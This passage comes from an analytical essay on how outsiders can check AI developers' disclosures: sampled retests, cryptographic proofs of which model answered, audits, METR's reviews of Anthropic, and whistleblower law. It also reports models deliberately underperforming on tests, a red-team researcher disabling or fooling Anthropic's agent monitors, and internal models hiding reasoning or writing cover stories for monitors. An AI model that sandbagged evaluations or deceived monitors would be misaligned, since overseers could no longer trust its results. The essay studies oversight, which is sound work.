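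The 212 scores came from the company with the most to gain or lose from them, but an outside tester could check a sample. If a developer had falsified 21 of them, a tester who reran 20 at random would have an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one false score. Rerunning the tests would expose invented scores but not weak elicitation, because a tester who used the developer's own settings would get the same low score.

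### Proving which model answered

A developer could still answer a tester's questions with a weaker model. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a three-step cryptographic method for ruling this out.

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact set of model weights without revealing them.
2. When the model answers a question, the developer's computers also produce a proof that those weights generated the answer.
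3. The tester checks the proof against the commitment.

Such proofs used to be far too slow. In February 2026, the best methods were still thousands of times slower than running a model normally, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released as open-source software in November, has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

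A developer wouldn't have to prove that every answer came from the right model. If it proved this for one answer in a thousand, computing costs would rise by roughly 7 to 10 per cent. The tester would have to choose which answers to check after receiving them, so that the developer couldn't use the right model only for those. If a weaker model had given 5 per cent of the answers, 60 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

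Another method, TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), takes less computation. It records a compact fingerprint of a model's intermediate calculations. It can detect a changed model, but the person checking has to run the same model to compare fingerprints, so it would suit an inspector who has a copy of the weights better than one who only sends questions.

Participants at a verification workshop thought it was technically feasible and commercially useful to prove which version of a model is running, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). An auditor could use such proofs to check whether customers are getting the same model that outside testers evaluated.

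But a developer could train a single model to recognise tests and do badly on them, and every proof would still be valid. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised emissions tests, and the same cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. To detect this in a model, testers would have to compare its test results with its performance in ordinary use.

A proof also can't show that the developer has no better model. Anthropic's system card states that Mythos 5.1 is neither Model 2 nor another internal model, Model 1. If Anthropic had not disclosed these models, METR could have tested Mythos 5.1 perfectly without learning that they existed. METR's summary of its Mythos 5.2 tests refers readers to its October assessment for a broader view of how far AI has automated Anthropic's research. METR saw much more of the company's internal information for that assessment.

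## Audits with access to the developer's records

Tests can show what a model does, but finding out what its developer believes about it requires an audit, in which someone from outside the company reads its records or talks to its staff. How much the auditor can learn depends on which records and staff the developer makes available.

| Access to | What an auditor can check | What could still escape |
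|---|---|---|
| Public model | what customers can get it to do | every stronger model in-house |
| Internal model | how far the best declared model is ahead | a model nobody mentions, or weak elicitation |
| Documents | whether public statements match private ones | anything nobody wrote down or handed over |
| Staff | which models people use, and how good they think those are | whatever the interviewees don't know or won't say |
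| Systems | logs, lists of models, running jobs | deleted records, and systems outside the agreed scope |

Documents and staff provide the most direct evidence of what a developer believes. An auditor could have learned from Boeing's 2013 minutes, but not from any test flight, why the company wanted to describe its flight software as an addition to an existing system.

Interviews can expose a hidden model if enough people know about it. If half the technical staff use it every day, it could come up in almost any conversation about their work. If only 5 per cent of staff know, an auditor who interviews 15 randomly chosen people has a 54 per cent chance of reaching at least one who does, and that person would still have to be willing to talk.

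Access to systems lets auditors find things they didn't know to ask about. A June progress report from METR (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research later found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week exercise there. The companies' own descriptions of their monitors might have revealed none of this, since the companies may not have known about it.

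### Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

Good access is little use if the auditor has a financial reason not to report what it finds. In many industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that reports problems may lose the client.

The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half got a new one:

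1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent staff went back to re-measure a random fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The re-measurements showed that 59 per cent actually did. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not implausibly clean. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

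Some audit firms worked under both systems during the experiment and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came at least partly from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms. The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, which makes it hard to say how much each one contributed, but random re-checks can catch repeated falsification even when they cover a minority of readings. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and inspectors randomly re-measure a fifth of all readings, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

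AI audits differ from this in several ways. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it accepts free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. But METR needs developers to give it access, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator can't do its job without access, much as a Gujarati auditor couldn't without customers.

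Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. It names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. But Anthropic still chooses them, although in principle someone other than management could have done so. In his reading of the August risk report, Mowshowitz noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its mission, had the power to request an external review of the report and hadn't used it. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which limits its independence.

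Assigning auditors at random would be difficult, because there are few frontier developers and few organisations that can assess them. The re-check would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could see the full evidence behind a randomly chosen part of the first evaluator's report and judge whether that evidence supports the conclusions. The same trade-secret protections would have to apply to the second evaluator, and the developer would have to admit another outside group to its premises.

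### METR's reviews of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study that METR conducted of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The study examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could deliberately cause harm there. The companies let METR test internal models, read their reasoning text, and examine unpublished evidence about how the companies controlled them.

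METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said the report noted every cut by the companies that was important to its conclusions.

METR designed this exercise for something else, but one like it could help detect understatement, because an evaluator that tests four companies' internal models within a month can compare them. If one company had plenty of chips but the best internal model it presented was no better than its product from the previous year, the evaluator would have good reason to ask whether the company had a better model it hadn't presented.

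But the companies took part voluntarily, and a developer with something to hide could have declined. METR had also admitted in 2025 that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them. Such a developer could leave a model off the list it gives METR, or brief its staff before their interviews. METR's findings are therefore more reliable when a company is mistaken or careless than when it is determined to deceive.

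METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with different access and different terms.

| Review | What METR worked from | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers, early 2026 | internal models and unpublished evidence | decide which unpublished evidence METR could disclose |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | veto or redact it, but it did neither |
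| Anthropic on research speed, November 2026 | internal data, interviews and the private risk report | redact unpublished information, which METR could then disclose it had done |

A company's right to veto a review can limit what readers learn from it, even if the company doesn't use that right. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked publication. Readers know that this review was published uncut, but they can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher one. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

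METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report, on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work. A reviewer with both drafts can see exactly what the public version leaves out. For a similar report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a version from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March, and described the differences. A company can easily improve a document once a reviewer objects, so publishing reviews of both versions preserves a record of what it first wrote.

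The most critical review was METR's assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the report's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. If METR had had only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. But evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research and development.

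The miscounted answer looks much more like a mistake than an attempt to mislead METR, since anyone attempting that would hardly have left the error where METR could find it. Readers of the public report couldn't have spotted it, because they saw only Anthropic's summary of the answers. METR also objected that the report ignored the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research long before it could do all of it. Six months later, Anthropic and METR disagreed about how close the company already was to such a speedup.

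### The threshold for research speed

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety framework gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is to have a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Nobody in this dispute thinks Anthropic had such a model.

The other is the AI-driven doubling in the speed of progress described earlier. The framework defines a doubling as making "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at a baseline speed. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, they would have to gain 20 a year for the speed to count as doubled.

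- The baseline has to cover both the speed Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it had seen without it. A company that had one unusually slow year can't use that year to make a return to normal look like a doubling.
- AI has to account plausibly for a substantial part of the doubling, but not all of it.
- If the trend continued, it would have to seem likely to lead to still faster progress.
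- An expected doubling counts, so the company can cross the threshold on the strength of a forecast.

A doubling of progress isn't the same as a doubling of researchers' productivity, which the framework says explicitly. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimated how different they are. Better models come from more training compute and from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two or three times as fast to make overall progress roughly twice as fast. Discovering methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so with the same compute

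speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)²

This gives a figure between 4 and 9. Cotra raises it to about 10, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. The estimate is very rough, but Anthropic's staff said in informal polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. They voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A company that told investors about a twelvefold gain and told a regulator that AI had barely affected its progress would still need to explain the difference.

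### What the August report said

The current wording of the threshold took effect in July 2026, according to Cotra, and the table of contents of Anthropic's August report lists it among the changes since the previous report. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of 2 but didn't otherwise play down AI's role. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products.

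The private version was less definite, and conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall," according to Brinsa.

METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private data, which would mean Anthropic was making 1.97 years of baseline progress in a year. That is short of the threshold of 2 by 0.03 of a year, or 11 days of baseline progress, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely.

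Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July is a separate question from whether it described the estimate well. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The cause of the acceleration was also in doubt. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the initial acceleration in 2025, though it believed AI had become a key reason the faster progress continued.

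METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The threshold was an early warning, so a company can cross it while its models are still fairly safe. If Anthropic did understate its speed in August, there is no sign that doing so hid an immediate catastrophic danger.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's access went well beyond the report. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR's team would have access like an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*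 that six people got this access, along with company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

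| Measure | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the analysis, for instance by assuming a different spread of difficulty among the benchmark tasks. METR thought most of these alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

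A central estimate of 1.9 is weak evidence that a doubling has not yet occurred. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 implies a standard error of about 0.16, while 1.9 is only 0.05 below 2. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that the true ratio is above 2 is nearly 40 per cent. This calculation is crude, and METR's baseline isn't exactly the one in Anthropic's framework.

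The 1.4 figure for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier models may have been scored too low, which would make the later improvement look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the acceleration. Many benchmarks are close to saturation, which makes improvement among the best models harder to measure.

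METR's access to unreleased models changed the result. Results from public models alone left room to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the newer internal models' scores make this argument hard to maintain, and that they raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in a recent system card, to about 1.9. The finding surprised many people, he adds, including METR's team. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which shows that informed outsiders can be badly wrong about a developer even when it isn't trying to fool them.

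METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, or 90 per cent faster, AI accounted for about 70 percentage points of the increase. Under Anthropic's framework, AI need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so the condition on causes looked easier to meet than the one on speed. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of AI's share.

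METR based this assessment on records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question. The check would have given an outsider a rare chance to compare a developer's computing records with its claims, though it would not have been a search for hidden training runs.

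One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. Conflicts like this are likely to recur, because frontier developers want to hire the people best able to audit them.

### What the public couldn't see

METR published a table of the evidence it had seen but couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. The evidence included measures of intermediate stages of model development, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, details of what might slow research down, and forecasts for future models. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

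Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its safety framework, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

This reason is credible because estimates of how fast particular methods are improving would help a rival decide where to put its researchers, even after the public had lost interest. The cuts also had a safety argument, if faster rivals make everyone less careful. But the same argument could justify removing almost any evidence that AI research is accelerating, since the best evidence is usually also the most useful to a competitor.

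METR reported Anthropic's reasoning but didn't endorse it. METR's own summary wasn't blocked, and its main conclusions ran in the press within hours. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is an accurate summary, but someone who read only that sentence wouldn't know that METR would have found a figure of 1.3 unsurprising.

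Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in September that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, so a company can hire a friendly one without being caught. Scientists outside the industry also need the evidence to form their own views. Cotra thought most company safety claims were too vague to verify, so investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence.

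Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and Mowshowitz wanted fewer cuts but preferred a redacted report to none. A regulator or second evaluator with access to the redacted material could use METR's table as a checklist, and Anthropic would not have to show anything to its rivals.

### Three versions of a securities filing

Within 15 days, Anthropic twice changed what it told investors about the same threshold. Zinner compared the company's *Form S-1* (2026), dated 26 October, with its two amendments.

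| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards. It "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold. The sentence about current models was gone. |

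METR published its assessment on 5 November, between the two amendments. The dates are consistent with Anthropic having changed its mind because of METR's findings, because it had finished its own analysis, or because its lawyers worried that investors would read one thing in the filing and another in METR's report.

Anthropic said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 said Anthropic didn't think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the framework allows the company to reach the threshold through expected progress, even if no single model has met it.

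There is a good argument for counting forecasts. The filing describes much of the available evidence as lagging. By the time benchmark scores prove that research has doubled in speed, the research behind them is months old, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check than observations. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment, so the public learned of the decision without seeing most of the evidence for it.

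It also learned of it in an odd place, the second amendment. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. A safety researcher might have missed the amendment, which an investor's lawyer would probably have read closely. Anthropic did say in the system card, though, that it would soon publish more on acceleration.

### Uncertainty, secrecy or careful wording

The simplest explanation of the August wording is that Anthropic didn't know whether it had crossed the threshold. Its central estimate was below two, and METR's much longer investigation still ended with a range from 1.3 to 3. Most of the researchers who had seen the evidence doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July. This uncertainty explains why Anthropic didn't declare a crossing, but it explains less well why the private report mentioned the possibility and the public report left it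 out. Companies often drop qualifications when they shorten a document, but this qualification concerned whether a safety threshold applied.

Commercial secrecy is a good explanation for the missing evidence in November but a poor one for the missing qualification in August. Telling readers that the true factor might exceed two wouldn't have revealed any method. It might have alarmed rivals slightly, but they already knew from the same report that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's research.

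The remaining possibility is that someone chose the public wording so that the company would appear not to have crossed its threshold. Under the rule S − L > pF, the saving would have to be large enough to justify this. Crossing the threshold triggers a plan Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", which includes recording critical development work and using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also calls for ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether models behave as intended. All of this would take money and staff time, some of which a three-month delay would save. Anthropic might also have wanted to avoid a bad headline shortly before a share sale.

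But the saving was probably modest. The framework doesn't require Anthropic to stop development, and its more demanding recommendations are for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In November, it declared the threshold met and said it was still evaluating the implications. L was also a reason not to understate, since faster research appeals to investors. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

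Anthropic's treatment of METR is stronger evidence against a plan to deceive. METR's staff started work on 12 August, two days before the public report came out, and Anthropic let them read the private version. In November it had the right to redact what they wrote about that version, but it left in the 1.97 and the admission that exceeding two was plausible. A company trying to hide the difference between its two reports would have had good reason to cut those passages. This is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions in November than in August, when it may not have expected anyone to compare the wording so closely.

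The wording alone does little to distinguish these explanations. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the company words its reports strategically. If its central estimate were just under two, a strategic company would almost certainly write "not yet by a factor of 2", say 95 per cent of the time. An honest company might write it 60 per cent of the time, because it is true of the central estimate. Seeing the phrase should therefore raise the observer's suspicion only to 28 per cent. In Gujarat, researchers needed readings from hundreds of plants, and repeat measurements, to show that reports of "just compliant" were usually inaccurate, whereas Anthropic has published only one number near one threshold.

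METR's audit established that the public report was less candid about the uncertainty than the private one, but not why. Earlier drafts, and staff messages about them, might show who removed the qualification and what reason they gave. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could force the company to produce such records.

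## Employees, leaks and visible traces

An outside auditor sees a developer's records for a few weeks. Employees see them all year, and any one of them can talk. If n people know a secret, and each independently discloses it with probability r in a given year, the chance that it survives the year is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, a secret that 50 people know has a 95 per cent chance of lasting the year, and one that 1,000 people know has a 37 per cent chance. The 0.1 per cent rate is only an illustration, and the result for a large group depends heavily on it.

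| Yearly chance that each person discloses | Secret survives a year, 50 people | Secret survives a year, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% |

A developer may need to keep the secret for less than a year. If its internal model is about two months ahead of public ones, the secret loses most of its value after two months, and 1,000 people at the middle rate would have an 85 per cent chance of keeping it that long.

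The number of people who could expose an understatement may also be much smaller than the number who know about the model. Suppose 1,000 employees use an internal model, but only 20 have read the confidential summary that plays it down to a regulator. Only those 20 can tell that the summary is misleading, and there is a 98 per cent chance that the secret will last a year. If the developer had to publish the summary, all 1,000 could compare it with what they see at work. According to the California State Assembly, however, legislators amended SB 53 so that developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of internally used models, and the summaries that go to the state are confidential. This keeps information from rivals but leaves fewer employees able to notice a false summary. A developer could avoid the problem by showing the summary to its technical staff, as Anthropic did with the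 redacted parts of an earlier risk report.

### Why insiders don't act independently

The formula assumes that each person decides independently, which is unrealistic for people who share an office and an employer. Suppose staff are content at half of all companies, where r is 0.01 per cent, and unhappy at the other half, where r is 0.19 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but a secret that 1,000 people know now has a 53 per cent chance of lasting the year instead of 37 per cent, because the leaks are concentrated at the unhappy companies. Colleagues may also each expect someone else to speak up, which might explain why none of the Boeing employees who knew about the alarming simulator test seem to have told the FAA. Where talking is dangerous, r can be tiny, as in the Soviet biological weapons programme that a defector exposed after about 17 years.

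One person's disclosure can also encourage others to speak up. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and got three senators with very different views on AI to back the same legislation. The following month, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, had invited Coxon to a hearing and urged other AI whistleblowers to testify. A general warning like Coxon's shows how worried an insider is, but a regulator looking for a hidden capability needs something it can check, such as a test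 result or the name of a model.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Speaking out can cost employees a lot of money. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

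SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives employees in California some protection. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a superior. Since SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, this should include reporting that a company has understated a dangerous ability. LawAI thinks employees had no protection for correcting such statements before SB 53. A narrower group of "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law. It isn't clear who belongs to this group. A court could limit it to a small safety team or include everyone who works on information security.

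The rules of proof favour covered employees. Under the text at FindLaw, an employee has to show only that a protected report probably contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order, such as reinstatement, must also consider whether the company's action would discourage other covered employees from using their rights.

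Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company has to tell the employee each month what it has done in response. Every quarter, it has to share the reports with its officers and directors, except that a director accused in a report does not receive it.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have several gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of the law, though LawAI notes that an employee could also sue for damages. The law covers reports to public authorities and certain people inside the company, so an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR can't rely on these protections. An employee who reveals only that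 a research model is far better than the company admits may have no protection if the company's statement wasn't about catastrophic risk.

Some other laws are broader than SB 53. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and doesn't require a danger to threaten more than 50 people. The EU's AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects family members, which LawAI thinks would matter in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

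No general federal law protects private employees who warn about AI risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if it breaks no law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues think the proposals get most things right, including a ban on contracts that force employees to take disputes to private arbitration. An employee who discovered that a model had a hidden ability to attack power grids would probably meet the "substantial and specific" standard, but one who discovered only that the company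 was six months ahead of its rivals might not.

### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. It relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources who know about the companies' internal debates and who described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

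OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Neither company disputed in its reply that it has much stronger models in-house.

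The number of sources makes the account hard to dismiss, but "far more powerful" isn't a test score and doesn't show how far ahead the models are. It is also hard to reconcile with the one-month lead that Anthropic's index showed for Model 2 in August. The sources may have been describing newer models or different abilities. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to call a reporter, so two dozen accounts can't establish what most staff think.

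The article also doesn't show that either company has understated anything. Anthropic had already disclosed that it had a stronger model than it sold, and the leaders of both companies have warned publicly about the risks. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, two dozen people would be 0.24 per cent, so the rate of 0.1 per cent in the first example isn't absurdly high for anonymous remarks. This comparison doesn't extend to handing over a document, which could end a career.

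The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the systems monitoring them. If so, testers who read a model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5, will find it harder to catch deliberate underperformance and will depend more on what employees tell them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing material with an outside AI safety organisation.

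OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company gave no more specific reason.

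The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR while METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. He said separately that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
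- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says she asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't remove it. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

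All three denied being the source of a news story about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in protecting their reputations. Both sides could also be partly right. A company can have a clear written policy, and staff who work with outsiders can routinely stretch it with their managers' approval until somebody decides to enforce it.

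Even if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53's whistleblower provisions might not protect him, because METR isn't a public authority and discussing an investigation with it isn't the same as reporting a danger or a breach of the law. This complicates outside audits, since evaluators learn a lot from ordinary conversations with staff, which may have less legal protection than a formal complaint to the attorney general.

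The researchers fear that their former colleagues will now say less, both inside the company and to outside experts. If the dismissals halved r from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, a secret known to 1,000 people would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting a year, up from 37 per cent. One management decision can change r for everyone at once, which is another reason not to treat insiders as independent. OpenAI's staff have also acted together, as when 394 of them signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development.

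But the effect could also be the opposite, because staff who think the approved channels are risky may turn to reporters instead. The Axios article appeared less than seven weeks after the dispute became public. Employees had also seen dismissals before. In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and that it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked. The dismissals will probably discourage routine contact with evaluators more than anonymous leaks, because anonymous leakers already expect to lose their jobs if caught.

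The letter asks OpenAI to set out exactly how employees may work with outside organisations, and to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Clear rules would also make a future dismissal easier to judge.

### A subpoena for Anthropic

If Congress subpoenaed Anthropic, as Piper suggests, Mowshowitz would want members to see METR's full report on research speed and everything else the company and Dario Amodei know and believe about the subject. That would include the forecasts behind Anthropic's November decision on its threshold. Congress could also summon employees instead of waiting for one to volunteer. They would have to appear, so they would be harder to accuse of disloyalty.

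Congress could use METR's table of redacted evidence to work out which documents to request. It would have to handle them carefully, because a leak would give rivals the details that Anthropic redacted.

Congress knows what to request from Anthropic because Anthropic let METR audit it. If Congress subpoenaed only Anthropic, other developers might conclude that refusing an audit is safer, which would be another example of the ratchet effect. Sending the same questions to every frontier developer would avoid this and cover companies the public knows much less about.

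### What a hidden model leaves in public view

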